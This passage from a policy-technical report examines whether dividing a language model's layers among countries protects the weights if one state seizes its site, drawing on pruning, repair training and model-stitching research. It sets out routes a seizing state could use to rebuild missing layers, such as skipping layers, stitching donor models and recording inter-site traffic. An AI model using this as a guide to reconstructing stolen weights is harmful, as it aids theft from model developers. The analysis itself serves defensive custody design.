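# Rebuilding a language model from one seized pipeline stage: what the missing layers would cost

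## What does a state hold if it seizes one stage of a split model?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its behaviour comes from its weights, billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts over an enormous quantity of text. Anyone with all the weights can run the model on their own machines and change it as they like, without paying to train their own. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) estimate that the leading training run of 2025 cost about half a billion dollars and project a cost of 6.6 billion for 2028, though they caution that the figures are rough.

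Countries that build such a model together therefore have a custody problem, because the government where a data centre stands can send in the police. One answer is split custody, which divides the weights among countries so that none of them can run the model alone. The version considered here divides the model by depth. A language model is a stack of layers, from a few dozen to over a hundred, and each country's site would hold only a consecutive block of them. A government that seized the site on its own soil would get that block and would have to replace the rest. Whether the split is a real safeguard depends on how much the replacement would cost, which depends on what the layers do.

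### From text to prediction

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A lookup table called the token embedding then converts each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers.

The vectors pass through the layers in order. Each layer has two parts. Attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. For splitting a model, the important fact is that a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes a change and adds it:

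x_next = x + layer(x)

The running total is called the residual stream. After 80 layers, it is x₀, the vector from the embedding table, plus 80 changes, each computed from the total so far. The vector has the same number of entries at every layer, so any layer's output has the right shape to be any other layer's input. But layer 41 was trained on vectors that layers 1 to 40 had already changed, and it can use only vectors like those.

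At the top, the output layer multiplies the last vector by a matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Training follows this path in both directions. The model predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual one. The program then works backwards from the output layer to the embedding, computing gradients, which show how to change each weight slightly to reduce the error. Each layer's gradient depends on everything above it and its input on everything below, so training fits each layer to the rest of the stack.

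### Four sites with twenty layers each

Pipeline parallelism, one of several ways to divide a model too large for a single chip, splits the model by depth. Each group of machines holds a consecutive run of layers, called a pipeline stage, and passes its output vectors to the next group. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, write a model with S stages as a chain of functions, F = f_S ∘ … ∘ f₂ ∘ f₁, where each f has its own weights and takes only the previous function's output as input. During training, gradients travel back along the same chain.

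The two ends of the chain carry something extra. In the system that Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, built for the company Pluralis Research, the first stage also owns the token embedding and the last one owns the output layer. Take a model of 80 layers, split in this manner among four sites:

| Site | Holds | Takes in | Puts out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | token embedding, layers 1–20 | text | vectors as they stand after layer 20 |
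| B | layers 21–40 | vectors after layer 20 | vectors after layer 40 |
| C | layers 41–60 | vectors after layer 40 | vectors after layer 60 |
| D | layers 61–80, output layer | vectors after layer 60 | probabilities for the next token |

A government that seizes any one site holds 20 layers (the held block) and lacks the other 60 (the missing layers). What it can do with the held block depends a good deal on which site it seized.

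A government that seizes site A can turn any text into exactly the vectors the full model would have at that depth, but it cannot turn those vectors into words. Site D includes the output layer and would give excellent predictions if given the right vectors, but only the missing 60 layers can compute them. With site B or site C, the government can neither put text in nor get words out. It has only a large computation that maps one set of unfamiliar vectors to another.

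The embedding and the output layer are small compared with the layers between them. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. At that size, the embedding table has about one billion entries, while a stage of 20 layers has about 17 billion. Some models, mostly smaller ones, use a single table for both the embedding and the output layer, so sites A and D would each need a copy.

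So the government has an undamaged quarter of the trained layers but still cannot run the model. If it takes the site in the middle of a training run, it also gets the optimiser state, the running averages of past gradients that training software keeps for every weight. In Avraham and colleagues' system, each stage keeps its own weights, gradients and optimiser state, and only the vectors and their gradients cross the boundary.

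### When every site has a full copy

Data parallelism divides the training text instead of the model. Every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes different data (Argonne National Laboratory, 2026). After each step, the copies pool their gradients and apply the same update, so they stay identical. Some memory-saving variants spread one copy across a group of GPUs, so a single machine may hold only fragments, but the site as a whole still holds the full model.

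Data-parallel training is close to the worst arrangement for custody because every site holds the complete model. If four sites are in four countries, any of the four governments can seize a full copy, and adding a site in a fifth country gives a fifth government the same opportunity. Spreading a project across borders divides control of the weights only if the sites hold different parts.

Pipeline and data parallelism are often used together. Avraham and colleagues recount that Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 chips with both, plus two further kinds of parallelism. The stage boundaries in that run were between machines in one cluster, but the kind of parallelism used between sites is what matters for a seizure.

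Developers who train a model across several sites have mostly put a full copy at each site, a method called data parallelism. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reports in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* that Google used data parallelism to divide the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby data-centre buildings. It also reports that NVIDIA tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI sketches a hypothetical ten-gigawatt run over 23 American sites, with data parallelism between the sites and pipeline parallelism only within them.

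Google's newer work also suggests that each site holds a full copy of the model. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard (2026) reports that his team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four separate US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The regions work as loosely coupled islands that occasionally exchange updates. Douillard does not specify what each island stores, but the system extends DiLoCo, a method in which each node holds a replica of the model (Epoch AI, *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, 2025).

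The Gemini and NVIDIA evidence is second-hand and dates from 2025, and developers could have changed their practice since without announcing it. But data parallelism is easier to run across distant sites, because each site can compute for a while before synchronising, whereas pipeline stages have to exchange vectors in both directions for every small batch of text. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses anyway and to spread out only when they run short of power. Splitting a model by layers between countries would be a political decision imposed on the engineers.

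### Models trained in stages over the internet

Some groups give each participant only one stage of a model. Pluralis Research does this because it wants volunteers with ordinary graphics cards to train large models together, and a card that cannot fit the whole model can fit a stage. Epoch AI names it as the notable exception, since most groups give each participant a replica, a full copy of the model. *Orion-100B*, Cruz's account of a similar effort at the company Macrocosmos, lists three of the best-known runs that used replicas: INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Covenant-72B.

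Pluralis' first public run, Node0, trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs around the world, each hosting the layers of one stage (Snewin, *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*). Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists the later runs and the amount of text each one processed.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | Set-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | over 1,700 consumer GPUs |
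| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 8.6 billion | about 500 billion | seven stages, 330 contributed machines |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 16 stages, 48 GPUs in five US data centres |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | test of a new routing system |

Pluralis-8B is the most informative of these. It trained for 40 days while machines joined and left, and Avraham and colleagues report that it came within a small margin of a conventionally trained reference model. It used computing power 63% as efficiently as a data centre would have. Orion-100B is a much larger model, but Cruz presents it as a demonstration that the system works, and the company stopped training after about two days to save money. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, it used about a fortieth as much computing as Pluralis-8B. Neither is near the frontier. At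 the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computing power behind the biggest models.

These runs show that training across distant stages works, though using ordinary internet links reduces throughput by roughly a third. A government project with dedicated fibre could presumably do better. Epoch AI notes that traffic between stages slows larger models less, because computation grows faster than communication as the vectors get longer.

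They are weaker evidence about custody, because the operator could put the whole model together. Avraham and colleagues describe a system in which no participant ever has the complete weights, and that is true of the contributors. But Pluralis' own machines saved checkpoints (snapshots of the weights) for every stage to cloud storage so that newcomers could load them, and Snewin describes collecting the checkpoints of the Node0 stages to move the model into standard software for evaluation. Pluralis had no reason to avoid this in an open research run.

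Governments that don't trust each other would have to guard a joint project's checkpoints as carefully as the running model. The Llama 3 405B run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, Avraham and colleagues note, and centralised clusters recover from such failures by saving their state often and restarting from the last copy. Seizing a site yields only one stage if each site stores snapshots of its own stage alone, but a site that keeps a common backup would yield the whole model, however the layers were divided among the GPUs.

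Running the finished model creates a similar temptation, because the obvious way to cut delay is to put a full copy in one place. If the model is split among four countries, every generated token has to go around all four sites. Light takes 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, according to Epoch AI, so a 20,000 km circuit takes a tenth of a second per token before any computing. Many users can share the pipeline, so total output need not fall much, but each user has to wait.

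### Proposals for split custody

Abecassis and colleagues want middle-sized economies to pool their data centres and train frontier models jointly across borders, but they do not discuss how the partners would divide the weights. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI, proposes founding members for an international project in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought labels the note as closer to work in progress than its usual publications. The nine proposed members are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

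Under this plan, the project would encrypt the model weights and give parts of them to each founding member, and two-thirds of the members would have to agree to decrypt them. This is meant to guard against the United States, which would have 52% of the votes and half of the computing power on its territory, taking over the data centres once the project had succeeded. Forethought adds the condition "if technically feasible".

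Forethought's proposal does not specify a split by layers or say what each part would contain. The only method it names is Shamir's Secret Sharing, which a footnote in the newsletter edition, *An international project to develop AGI*, gives as an example. In that scheme the secret, which could be the key to the encrypted weights, is the value of a random polynomial at zero, and each member receives the polynomial's value at one other point. For a threshold of six out of nine, the polynomial has degree five, so six points determine it and therefore the key. With five points, every possible key remains equally likely, so five members acting together would learn nothing about the key, and neither would a government that seized one share.

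A run of layers, by contrast, is a usable fragment of the model. It also fits badly with a two-thirds rule. If any six of nine members must be able to assemble the model from plain fragments, then at least four members must hold each layer, because with only three holders the other six would lack it. The average member would then have to keep at least four-ninths of the model, or about 36 layers out of 80. If each country instead holds a small, unique stage, every member must take part and any one can block the others, which may or may not be what the governments want.

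Secret sharing protects weights only in storage. Once six members unlock the model, some machines have to hold the weights in usable form, and if those machines run it data-parallel in several countries, each country has the whole model in memory. Splitting by layers applies to this period, when the model is in use or in training. A project could use secret-shared keys for stored copies and split the running model into separate stages.

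The other line of work on dividing weights is commercial. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, argued that volunteers will pay for training only if the finished model earns money, which it can do only if no participant can take it. He proposed that extracting a usable version should take more computing power than training from scratch. In 2024 this was a design goal that had not been demonstrated. The standard also suits the custody question, since a stolen stage doesn't help a government rebuild the model if starting from it saves no computing power. Long and colleagues later turned the standard into a ratio, the computing power needed to produce an equivalent model divided by the computing power used to train the original. A ratio near one means that the split protects the model well.

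### What the seizing state has and lacks

How low that ratio can go depends on what the government has besides the seized block. We assume that it has the block's unencrypted weights, knows the architecture of the whole model, and has its own chips and as much public text as it can collect. We also assume that it lacks the other three stages, cannot query the running model, and has no recording of the traffic between the sites.

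Assuming that the seized weights are unencrypted favours the seizing state. Forethought wants kill switches in every data centre, and a variant in its footnotes has each member own a fraction of the GPUs and destroy them if the others break the terms. A host country that moved slowly might find ruined machines. But these defences are separate from the split and depend on someone acting in time, so the value of the split has to be judged for the case where they fail.

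The safer of the two assumptions is that the state knows the architecture. The shapes of the seized matrices reveal the length of the vectors and the design of a layer, and a partner in a joint project would have had the plans from the beginning. Long and colleagues likewise allow the architecture, training settings and data to be public, and rely only on the weights staying secret.

Chips vary most from country to country. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of world AI computing power at about 75%, the Chinese share at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. For October 2025 they count the equivalent of 1,079,000 NVIDIA H100 chips in the United States and 79,000 in the other G7 countries combined. The count must miss many chips, because Epoch AI estimated the world stock at 15.7 million two months later, and the shares could be off as well. Even so, Canada has far fewer chips of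 its own than China. The answer will often depend on whether the held block reduces the work of rebuilding enough to put it within a particular country's reach, and a country with plenty of chips might not need that reduction.

Public text is enough for the main phase of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary documents. Abecassis and colleagues say that most of the data for frontier models is public, but the most expensive part, which experts write and label, is usually private. A government using public text could therefore hope to restore the basic model more easily than the effects of later training.

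The two remaining exclusions both favour the defenders. With access to the running model, the government could train its replacement layers to imitate the model's answers. A recording of the traffic would be even more useful, because it would contain the exact vectors that entered and left the missing stages. A government that had hosted the site for a year before seizing it could easily have made such a recording.

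## What happens to a language model when some of its layers are skipped?

The easiest thing a government could do about its 60 missing layers is to leave them out and run the rest. Engineers who want smaller and faster models have been deleting layers from finished ones for years, a technique called pruning, and the models often still work. Some have lost close to half their layers and scored almost as well as before on multiple-choice exams. If models in general need only some of their layers, splitting a model by depth protects it less than the number of missing layers suggests.

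### Why the model still runs

A language model can run with a layer skipped because each layer only adds a change to a vector, called the residual stream, that passes through the model. If an engineer deletes layer 41, layer 42 receives the vector as it stood after layer 40. The vector lacks layer 41's change, but layer 42 can still process it.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, write the final vector of a model with L layers as a sum, where f_k is the change that layer k computes:

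x_L = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₁) + … + f_L(x_{L−1})

Each layer computes its term from the running total, so deleting layer k removes its own term and also gives every later layer an input slightly different from those it saw in training. Without the second effect, losing one term of 80 would hardly matter. Both effects are small when layer k barely changes the total. Gromov and colleagues therefore predicted that late layers would be safer to delete than early ones, because an early deletion disturbs every layer above it. They also expected that a whole block of consecutive layers could be deleted if together they barely change the total.

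### Deleting one layer

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested eight models with 12 to 48 layers each: four from OpenAI's GPT-2 family and four from Pythia, a set of open models built for research. On a million tokens of public text, they skipped each layer in turn and compared the model's top prediction for the next token with the intact model's. They also swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, so that both still ran but in the wrong order.

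Without retraining, models with a layer deleted or two neighbouring layers swapped typically kept 72–95% of the original's prediction accuracy. Models with more layers were less affected, and swapping two neighbours did less harm than deleting one of them. The order of neighbouring layers in the middle of a model therefore matters less than one might expect, given that all the layers are trained together. Lad and colleagues suspect that the residual stream lets training build many short, overlapping paths through the network, so no single path is essential.

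The first layer was the main exception. Without it, the models spread their predictions so widely over the vocabulary that they were useless. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding table, since every later layer depends on how it prepares each token. Swapping the last layer with its neighbour ruined the Pythia models' predictions, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept theirs. This may be because OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and probably encourages redundancy.

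*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) found a similar contrast in the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium. The model kept 96.6% of its average accuracy on six tests after losing a redundant layer near the bottom of the stack, but only 62.5% after losing the first layer. All of these models are small by current standards, and the largest has 6.9 billion parameters.

### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues then hypothesized that language models process text in four stages. The evidence is partly their own and partly from earlier studies of where in a model particular information appears.

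| Proposed stage | Where | What the layers would do | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detokenization | first few layers | join fragments of words and names into whole units | attention goes mostly to nearby tokens; deletion is catastrophic |
| Feature engineering | up to about the middle | work out what the text is about | facts about the text become easier to detect, but the next token does not |
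| Prediction ensembling | from about the middle | turn those features into candidate next tokens | neurons that raise the odds of particular tokens appear and become common |
| Residual sharpening | last few layers | remove candidates and adjust confidence | neurons that lower the odds of particular tokens outnumber those that raise them |

The stages have fuzzy boundaries and can overlap. The curves behind the table are averages over many tokens, and the model may process a name or a sum differently from an ordinary word. If the account is roughly right, site A in the earlier example prepares the text, site B finishes analysing it, and sites C and D turn the analysis into a prediction.

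Later work on bigger models supports the division at the middle. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. It has 80 layers, like the example, so its midpoint is the boundary between sites B and C. For each layer, they compared the size of the change it made with the size of the vector the change was added to. This relative change was steady through the first half, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers.

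Csordás and colleagues then skipped layers one at a time and measured how much this altered the changes made by later layers. Skipping a layer in the first half altered them a good deal, while skipping one in the second half altered them little and had almost no effect on how the model processed later tokens. But the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones for predicting the current token. The researchers conclude that the first half gathers information and builds on it, while the second half makes many fairly independent adjustments to the prediction. Most of these measurements come from only ten maths problems, though the same pattern appeared in other Llama and Qwen models.

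Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, describe a similar progression as "Guess-then-Refine". When they converted the vectors from early layers directly into predictions, the top candidates were mostly very common tokens. Deeper layers replaced these with words that fit the context.

Nobody has published such measurements for frontier models, so it matters whether the pattern changes with size. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) compared models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models used more layers for substantial computation, but the share of layers they used stayed about the same. Neither training a model to reason at length nor giving it harder problems raised that share. A frontier model with more layers may therefore have a similar proportion that does little,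 although the largest model tested was far smaller than a frontier model.

### Removing a third or a half

The deletion tests are a poor guide to the effect of losing dozens of layers, because the damage compounds. Garcia measured the damage in perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Removing one redundant layer from GPT-2 Medium raised perplexity by about 5%. Removing two raised it by 11.8%, and removing three by 22.3%, although the increases from removing each of the three alone add up to only about 17%. Each deletion makes the input to the remaining layers a little less like what they were trained on.

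Gromov and colleagues pushed much further, with seven open-weight models of 32 to 80 layers. They chose which layers to remove by running the intact model on ordinary web text and recording the vector after every layer. For a run of n layers, they then measured the angle between the vector going in (x) and the vector coming out (y):

d = (1/π) · arccos( x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖) )

The result is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and ½ if they are perpendicular. The researchers deleted the run of layers with the smallest average distance and joined the layers on either side. In most of the models, the smallest distances were in the deeper half. Runs that included the last layer had some of the largest distances, so the researchers concluded that one should never remove that layer.

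They tested the shortened models on MMLU, an exam with four options per question, on which guessing scores 25%. Accuracy stayed nearly flat as layers were removed, then fell abruptly to chance. The drop came after removing about 20% of the layers in the Qwen models, 25% in Microsoft's Phi-2, 35% in Mistral 7B and 45–55% in the Llama 2 models. Llama 2 70B lost somewhere between 30 and 40 of its 80 layers before its score collapsed.

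After each deletion, Gromov and colleagues briefly retrained the model to smooth the join, where a layer now receives vectors from much lower in the stack. They used QLoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged, stores them at low precision and trains a small set of extra weights. This repair took 5,000 steps on 164 million or 328 million tokens, and each experiment needed only one GPU. Meta trained Llama 2 on about two trillion tokens, roughly 6,000 times as many as the repair of the 70B model used.

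Repair only slightly delayed the collapse in MMLU scores, but it helped next-token prediction much more. Without repair, next-token prediction collapsed at about the same point as the MMLU scores. With repair, the prediction error rose slowly and steadily, in Llama 2 70B until at least 80% of the layers were gone. A model cut that far still predicts ordinary text to some extent, but does no better than random guessing on MMLU's four-choice questions.

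That slow rise is larger than it looks, because Gromov and colleagues divide the error by the error of uniform random guessing, which for Llama 2 is about 10.4 units. An increase of 0.05 on their scale would multiply Llama 2's perplexity by about 1.7.

The researchers also tried a cruder method, deleting the deepest layers, except the last one, without measuring any angles. The results were poor before repair, but afterwards this method did nearly as well as the first on every test. Gromov and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the short training repairs the join and does not teach the model anything new. The training used so little text that it could hardly have done more.

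### The choice of layers

How many layers a model can lose depends on which ones are removed, and common methods for choosing them select different layers. Garcia removed five of the 36 layers (numbered 0 to 35) of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, using several published measures of layer importance to choose them, and did no repair training.

| How the layers were scored | Layers removed | Rise in perplexity |
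| --- | --- | --- |
| swap two layers and see how far the output shifts | 15, 17, 18, 19, 20 | 45% |
| delete a layer, score the rest again, repeat | 17, 18, 19, 20, 21 | 46% |
| copy one layer over another and see how far the output shifts | 25, 28, 30, 31, 32 | 117% |
| compare each layer's input with its output | 7, 8, 11, 15, 17 | 260% |
| estimate importance from gradients | 1, 2, 3, 29, 35 | 542% |

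The worst set includes three of the first four layers and the last one. But position isn't a reliable guide either, since removing layer 6 alone raised perplexity by 74%, more than removing the best five together, while removing layer 17 alone raised it by only 2.5%. The ranking of the measures also changes between models. On Llama 3.1 8B, copying and swapping were equally good guides, but removing five layers chosen by comparing inputs with outputs raised perplexity by 765%, against 142% for a random choice.

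That last measure is close to the angle Gromov and colleagues used. The results differ partly because they removed one continuous run of layers and repaired the join, whereas Garcia picked layers by their individual scores and measured the damage without repair. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, 200 steps of repair training removed about half of the added perplexity. The main comparison uses only 5,000 words of Wikipedia text, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large gaps between the rows.

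The effect also depends on which half of a layer is removed. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which Mistral 7B still scored above 60% on MMLU without the attention part of 12 layers, but below 30% without the feed-forward part of only four. In the paper's own tests, models that had lost attention parts often kept their accuracy, but their confidence matched it less well.

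All these measures need the complete model, because they either record its internal vectors or compare its output before and after a change. The researchers could remove layers safely because they could test the whole model first.

### Arithmetic and code

Removing layers lowers a model's MMLU exam scores less than its scores on other tests, because the model only has to rank four answers and much of what it needs is factual knowledge. When Gromov and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, its score fell as soon as they removed any layers. The same happened on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending to a short passage.

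In *Llama SLayer 8B*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024) deleted or inserted layers in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B to find out which ones mattered. They report that the altered models scored zero on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, which is why they used multiple-choice tests instead. This is weak evidence, because they mention the scores only to explain their choice of tests and don't break them down by layer. The intact Llama 2 7B also solved only about 15% of GSM8K, so its score had little room to fall.

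Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, tested newer models with much better starting scores. Deleting a single layer did not always ruin a model, which suggests that the zeros were not a general rule. Some early layers of Qwen 2.5 7B and some deep layers of Llama 3.1 8B could be deleted with little effect. Deleting certain other single layers caused sharp drops in maths and coding performance, and the depth of those layers differed between models. News summarisation hardly suffered unless the deletion garbled the model's text altogether.

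Removing certain layers damaged basic skills that longer reasoning depends on. To separate errors in arithmetic from errors in following a long written solution, Shrestha and colleagues gave the models 200 short sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and looked only at the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama reduced accuracy even on these sums. In the coding tests, removing certain layers made the models fail to close brackets.

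Repair training recovered only some of this loss. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers, then trained the shortened models on answers the intact models had written. Llama regained about 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks that required it to write out an answer. They then tried more favourable conditions, training every weight on answers to GSM8K's practice problems. Pruning had cut Llama's score on the GSM8K test from 79.3% to 0.9%, and training raised it to 51.5% at best. Qwen fell from 89.4% to 2.1% and recovered to 65.2%, while Mistral, which scored 46.1% when intact, reached only 11.3% after training.

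More training might close the gap, since these experiments used a single GPU and moderate amounts of text. The best evidence about longer repair comes from Minitron, which was made by removing half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and training the rest on about 94 billion tokens to imitate a complete model. That is nearly 300 times as much text as Gromov and colleagues used. Shrestha and colleagues trained Minitron somewhat further and found that it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original model's score. They treat this result as only suggestive, because Minitron differs from their other models in several ways, and they don't claim that full recovery is impossible.

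### From pruning to a seized stage

Llama 2 70B can lose nearly half its layers and still pass an exam, but this is weak evidence that a government could defeat split custody by seizing a quarter of them. In the pruning experiments, researchers removed layers the model could spare, kept both ends of the stack, and rarely removed as much as three-quarters of it. A seizing state gets whichever 20 layers were at the site, so it lacks 75% of the model, always including at least one end. No model that Gromov and colleagues tested stayed above chance on MMLU after losing much more than 55% of its layers.

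Site A, which holds the embedding and layers 1 to 20, comes closest to the published experiments. If an engineer removed 59 layers from an 80-layer model by the cruder method, deleting from the top but sparing the last layer, the remaining model would have everything site A holds plus layer 80 and the output layer. The results for Llama 2 70B suggest that this model, after a brief repair, would predict ordinary text with some skill but do no better than random guessing on the exam.

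It would also be much worse than a small complete model. A quarter of Llama 2 70B has about 17 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the whole of Llama 2 7B, but the intact 7B model scores well above chance. The first 20 layers of the large model were trained to produce vectors for the 60 layers above them, and most of what they compute is of no use without those layers. Even this poor result assumes that the state has layer 80 and the output layer, which are at site D. The state would have to train substitutes for them, and the result would depend on how well new layers can learn to work with frozen ones.

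Site D is in a worse position if the state only skips the missing layers. The state would have to feed the vectors from an embedding table straight into layer 61, and removing the first layer alone wrecked every model that Lad and colleagues tested. Csordás and colleagues argue that the late layers mostly refine a prediction from information that the first half has gathered. If they are right, the layers at Site D would have almost nothing to refine. None of these studies removed the first three-quarters of a model, probably because that would not be a sensible way to make a model smaller.

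With sites B and C, skipping is no help at all, because the state would still lack both the embedding and the output layer.

The state might try to fill the empty places with copies of the layers it has. Garcia tested copying by overwriting one layer with another and measuring how much the predictions changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, a layer could replace its neighbour with little effect in 27 of 31 adjacent pairs. In Qwen3-8B, the effect was not small for any of the 102 pairs tested. The test also replaced only one layer at a time, usually with a near neighbour, and left every other layer in place. A state with site B would need to fill 60 places, some of them 40 layers from any it has, including the specialised layers at the two ends. Blending layers went badly even on a small scale, because two layers can do almost the same job with quite different weights. When Garcia averaged the weights of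 two nearly interchangeable neighbouring layers in GPT-2 Medium, perplexity rose by 677%.

A state that seized one stage could use only some of these repair methods. The training used by Gromov and colleagues needs only public text, so any government could do it, but its main effect was to smooth a join between layers that were already good. The more ambitious repairs, which recovered some of the lost maths ability, relied on a complete model to write the answers or supply the predictions to imitate. Assuming the state can't access the running system, it doesn't have the complete version of the model it seized. It could use a different model as the teacher, but it would then be copying that model's abilities instead of recovering the seized model's.

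Because of redundancy, the state might not need to replace every missing layer. Suppose a frontier model, like Llama 2 70B, could lose nearly half of its 80 layers and still do well on multiple-choice questions. A state with site A would then hold about half of the layers needed for that purpose, and might need to supply some 20 more instead of 60. But a state with site C would hold mostly layers that the pruners delete first, so redundancy would also make its block less useful. The saving also applies only to abilities that survive pruning. Maths and code scores fell with the first few deletions, so for those abilities the state would probably have to replace much more of the missing stack.

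## Can layers from another model fill the gap?

Developers have published the full weights of many models, and the state could use one of these open-weight models as a donor to fill the 60 missing places. The donor's layers would go below the seized block, above it, or both. Researchers have been joining parts of different networks for over a decade, a technique they call stitching, mostly to find out whether the networks work alike inside.

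### The connecting map

To stitch model A to model B, an engineer runs a text through the first layers of A, converts the residual stream into the form that B uses, and finishes the computation in the remaining layers of B. The conversion is necessary even if both models have vectors of the same length. Each training run gives its own meanings to the directions of the vector space, so a direction that marks French text in A might mark nothing in particular in B. The usual conversion multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

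h_B = W h_A + b

Here h_A is the vector for one token after the last layer that runs in A, and h_B stands in for the vector that B would have had at that point. The same W and b apply to every token.

Llama 3 8B has vectors of 4,096 numbers, half as long as those of Llama 3 70B. A map from the first to the second has 4,096 × 8,192 = 33,554,432 entries in W and 8,192 in b, about 33.6 million in total. A stage of 20 layers in the 70B model has about 500 times as many parameters. Any state with a modest cluster could therefore fit the map, but it is uncertain how well the joined model would work.

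### From image networks to language models

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced stitching layers to test whether two image-recognition networks capture the same visual information. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) developed the idea into a general tool for comparing networks. It used a deliberately weak connecting layer, so that the layer could align the two networks' vectors without improving the model. It also measured a "stitching penalty", the extra error of the joined network compared with the network that supplied its upper layers.

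Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, applied the method to three pairs of language models. In each pair, one developer trained both models on the same data, and the two share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. The researchers picked a layer in the smaller model and paired it with the layer in the larger model whose vectors correlated most strongly with its own on a small sample of text. They then fitted a map in each direction on up to about 200 million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of what Meta used to train Llama 2. They trained the maps to reproduce the other model's vectors, which takes much less compute than training them to predict text, since that requires computing gradients through the upper layers of both models.

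The table gives each model's loss on web text. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better.

| Pair (joined at layer) | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Starts in smaller, ends in larger | Starts in larger, ends in smaller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 70M (3) and 160M (4) | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small (6) and medium (10) | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
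| Gemma 2 2B (20) and 9B (33) | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues found that each joined model's loss was 8% to 39% higher than that of the model that supplied its upper layers, which they consider close enough to show that the models share many features. A state would care more about the comparison with the smaller model running alone, and none of the six joined models beat it. The best result was a tie, from GPT-2 small joined to the upper layers of GPT-2 medium. Gemma 2 2B joined to the upper layers of Gemma 2 9B had a perplexity of about 27, against 12 for the small model alone. They conclude that a linear map does not recover the larger model's full performance, and that the weaker model limits the result.

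### Why the weaker model sets the limit

The matrix W can rotate, stretch and combine the numbers in the donor's vector, but it can't add information that the vector lacks. Suppose a late layer of a strong model helps choose the next step of a proof, and relies on an earlier layer having computed that some number is even. If the donor's early layers never computed that, no choice of W can put it into the residual stream for the late layer to use.

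The upper layers could in principle exceed this ceiling by computing part of what is missing, since the donor's vectors still contain the text in some form. But the layers below learned to do that job during training, and the upper layers can't learn it if their weights are frozen (kept unchanged).

A difference in width adds another limit. Vectors that start with 4,096 numbers fill at most a 4,096-dimensional slice of an 8,192-dimensional space, however good the map. In any direction at right angles to that slice, the upper layers receive the same value for every token. Chen and colleagues also found that features of sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features of meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. They suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for increasingly specific meanings. If so, the features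 a donor lacks are probably among those that make a frontier model worth stealing.

Reversing the order, so that the larger model's early layers feed the smaller model's late layers, gave a worse result than the smaller model alone in all three pairs. The early layers supply extra features, but the late layers never learned to use them.

A more elaborate map seems to add little to a linear one. *BridgeKV* (2026) compared five designs for transferring the stored attention data of Llama 3.1 8B into Llama 3.2 1B. The best, a linear map with a small nonlinear correction, scored 67.0 on a measure of overlap with reference answers, compared with 64.4 for the plain linear map.

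### Models from different developers

Two sizes of the same model are an easy case. A state would probably use a donor model from a different developer, and the evidence on such pairs conflicts.

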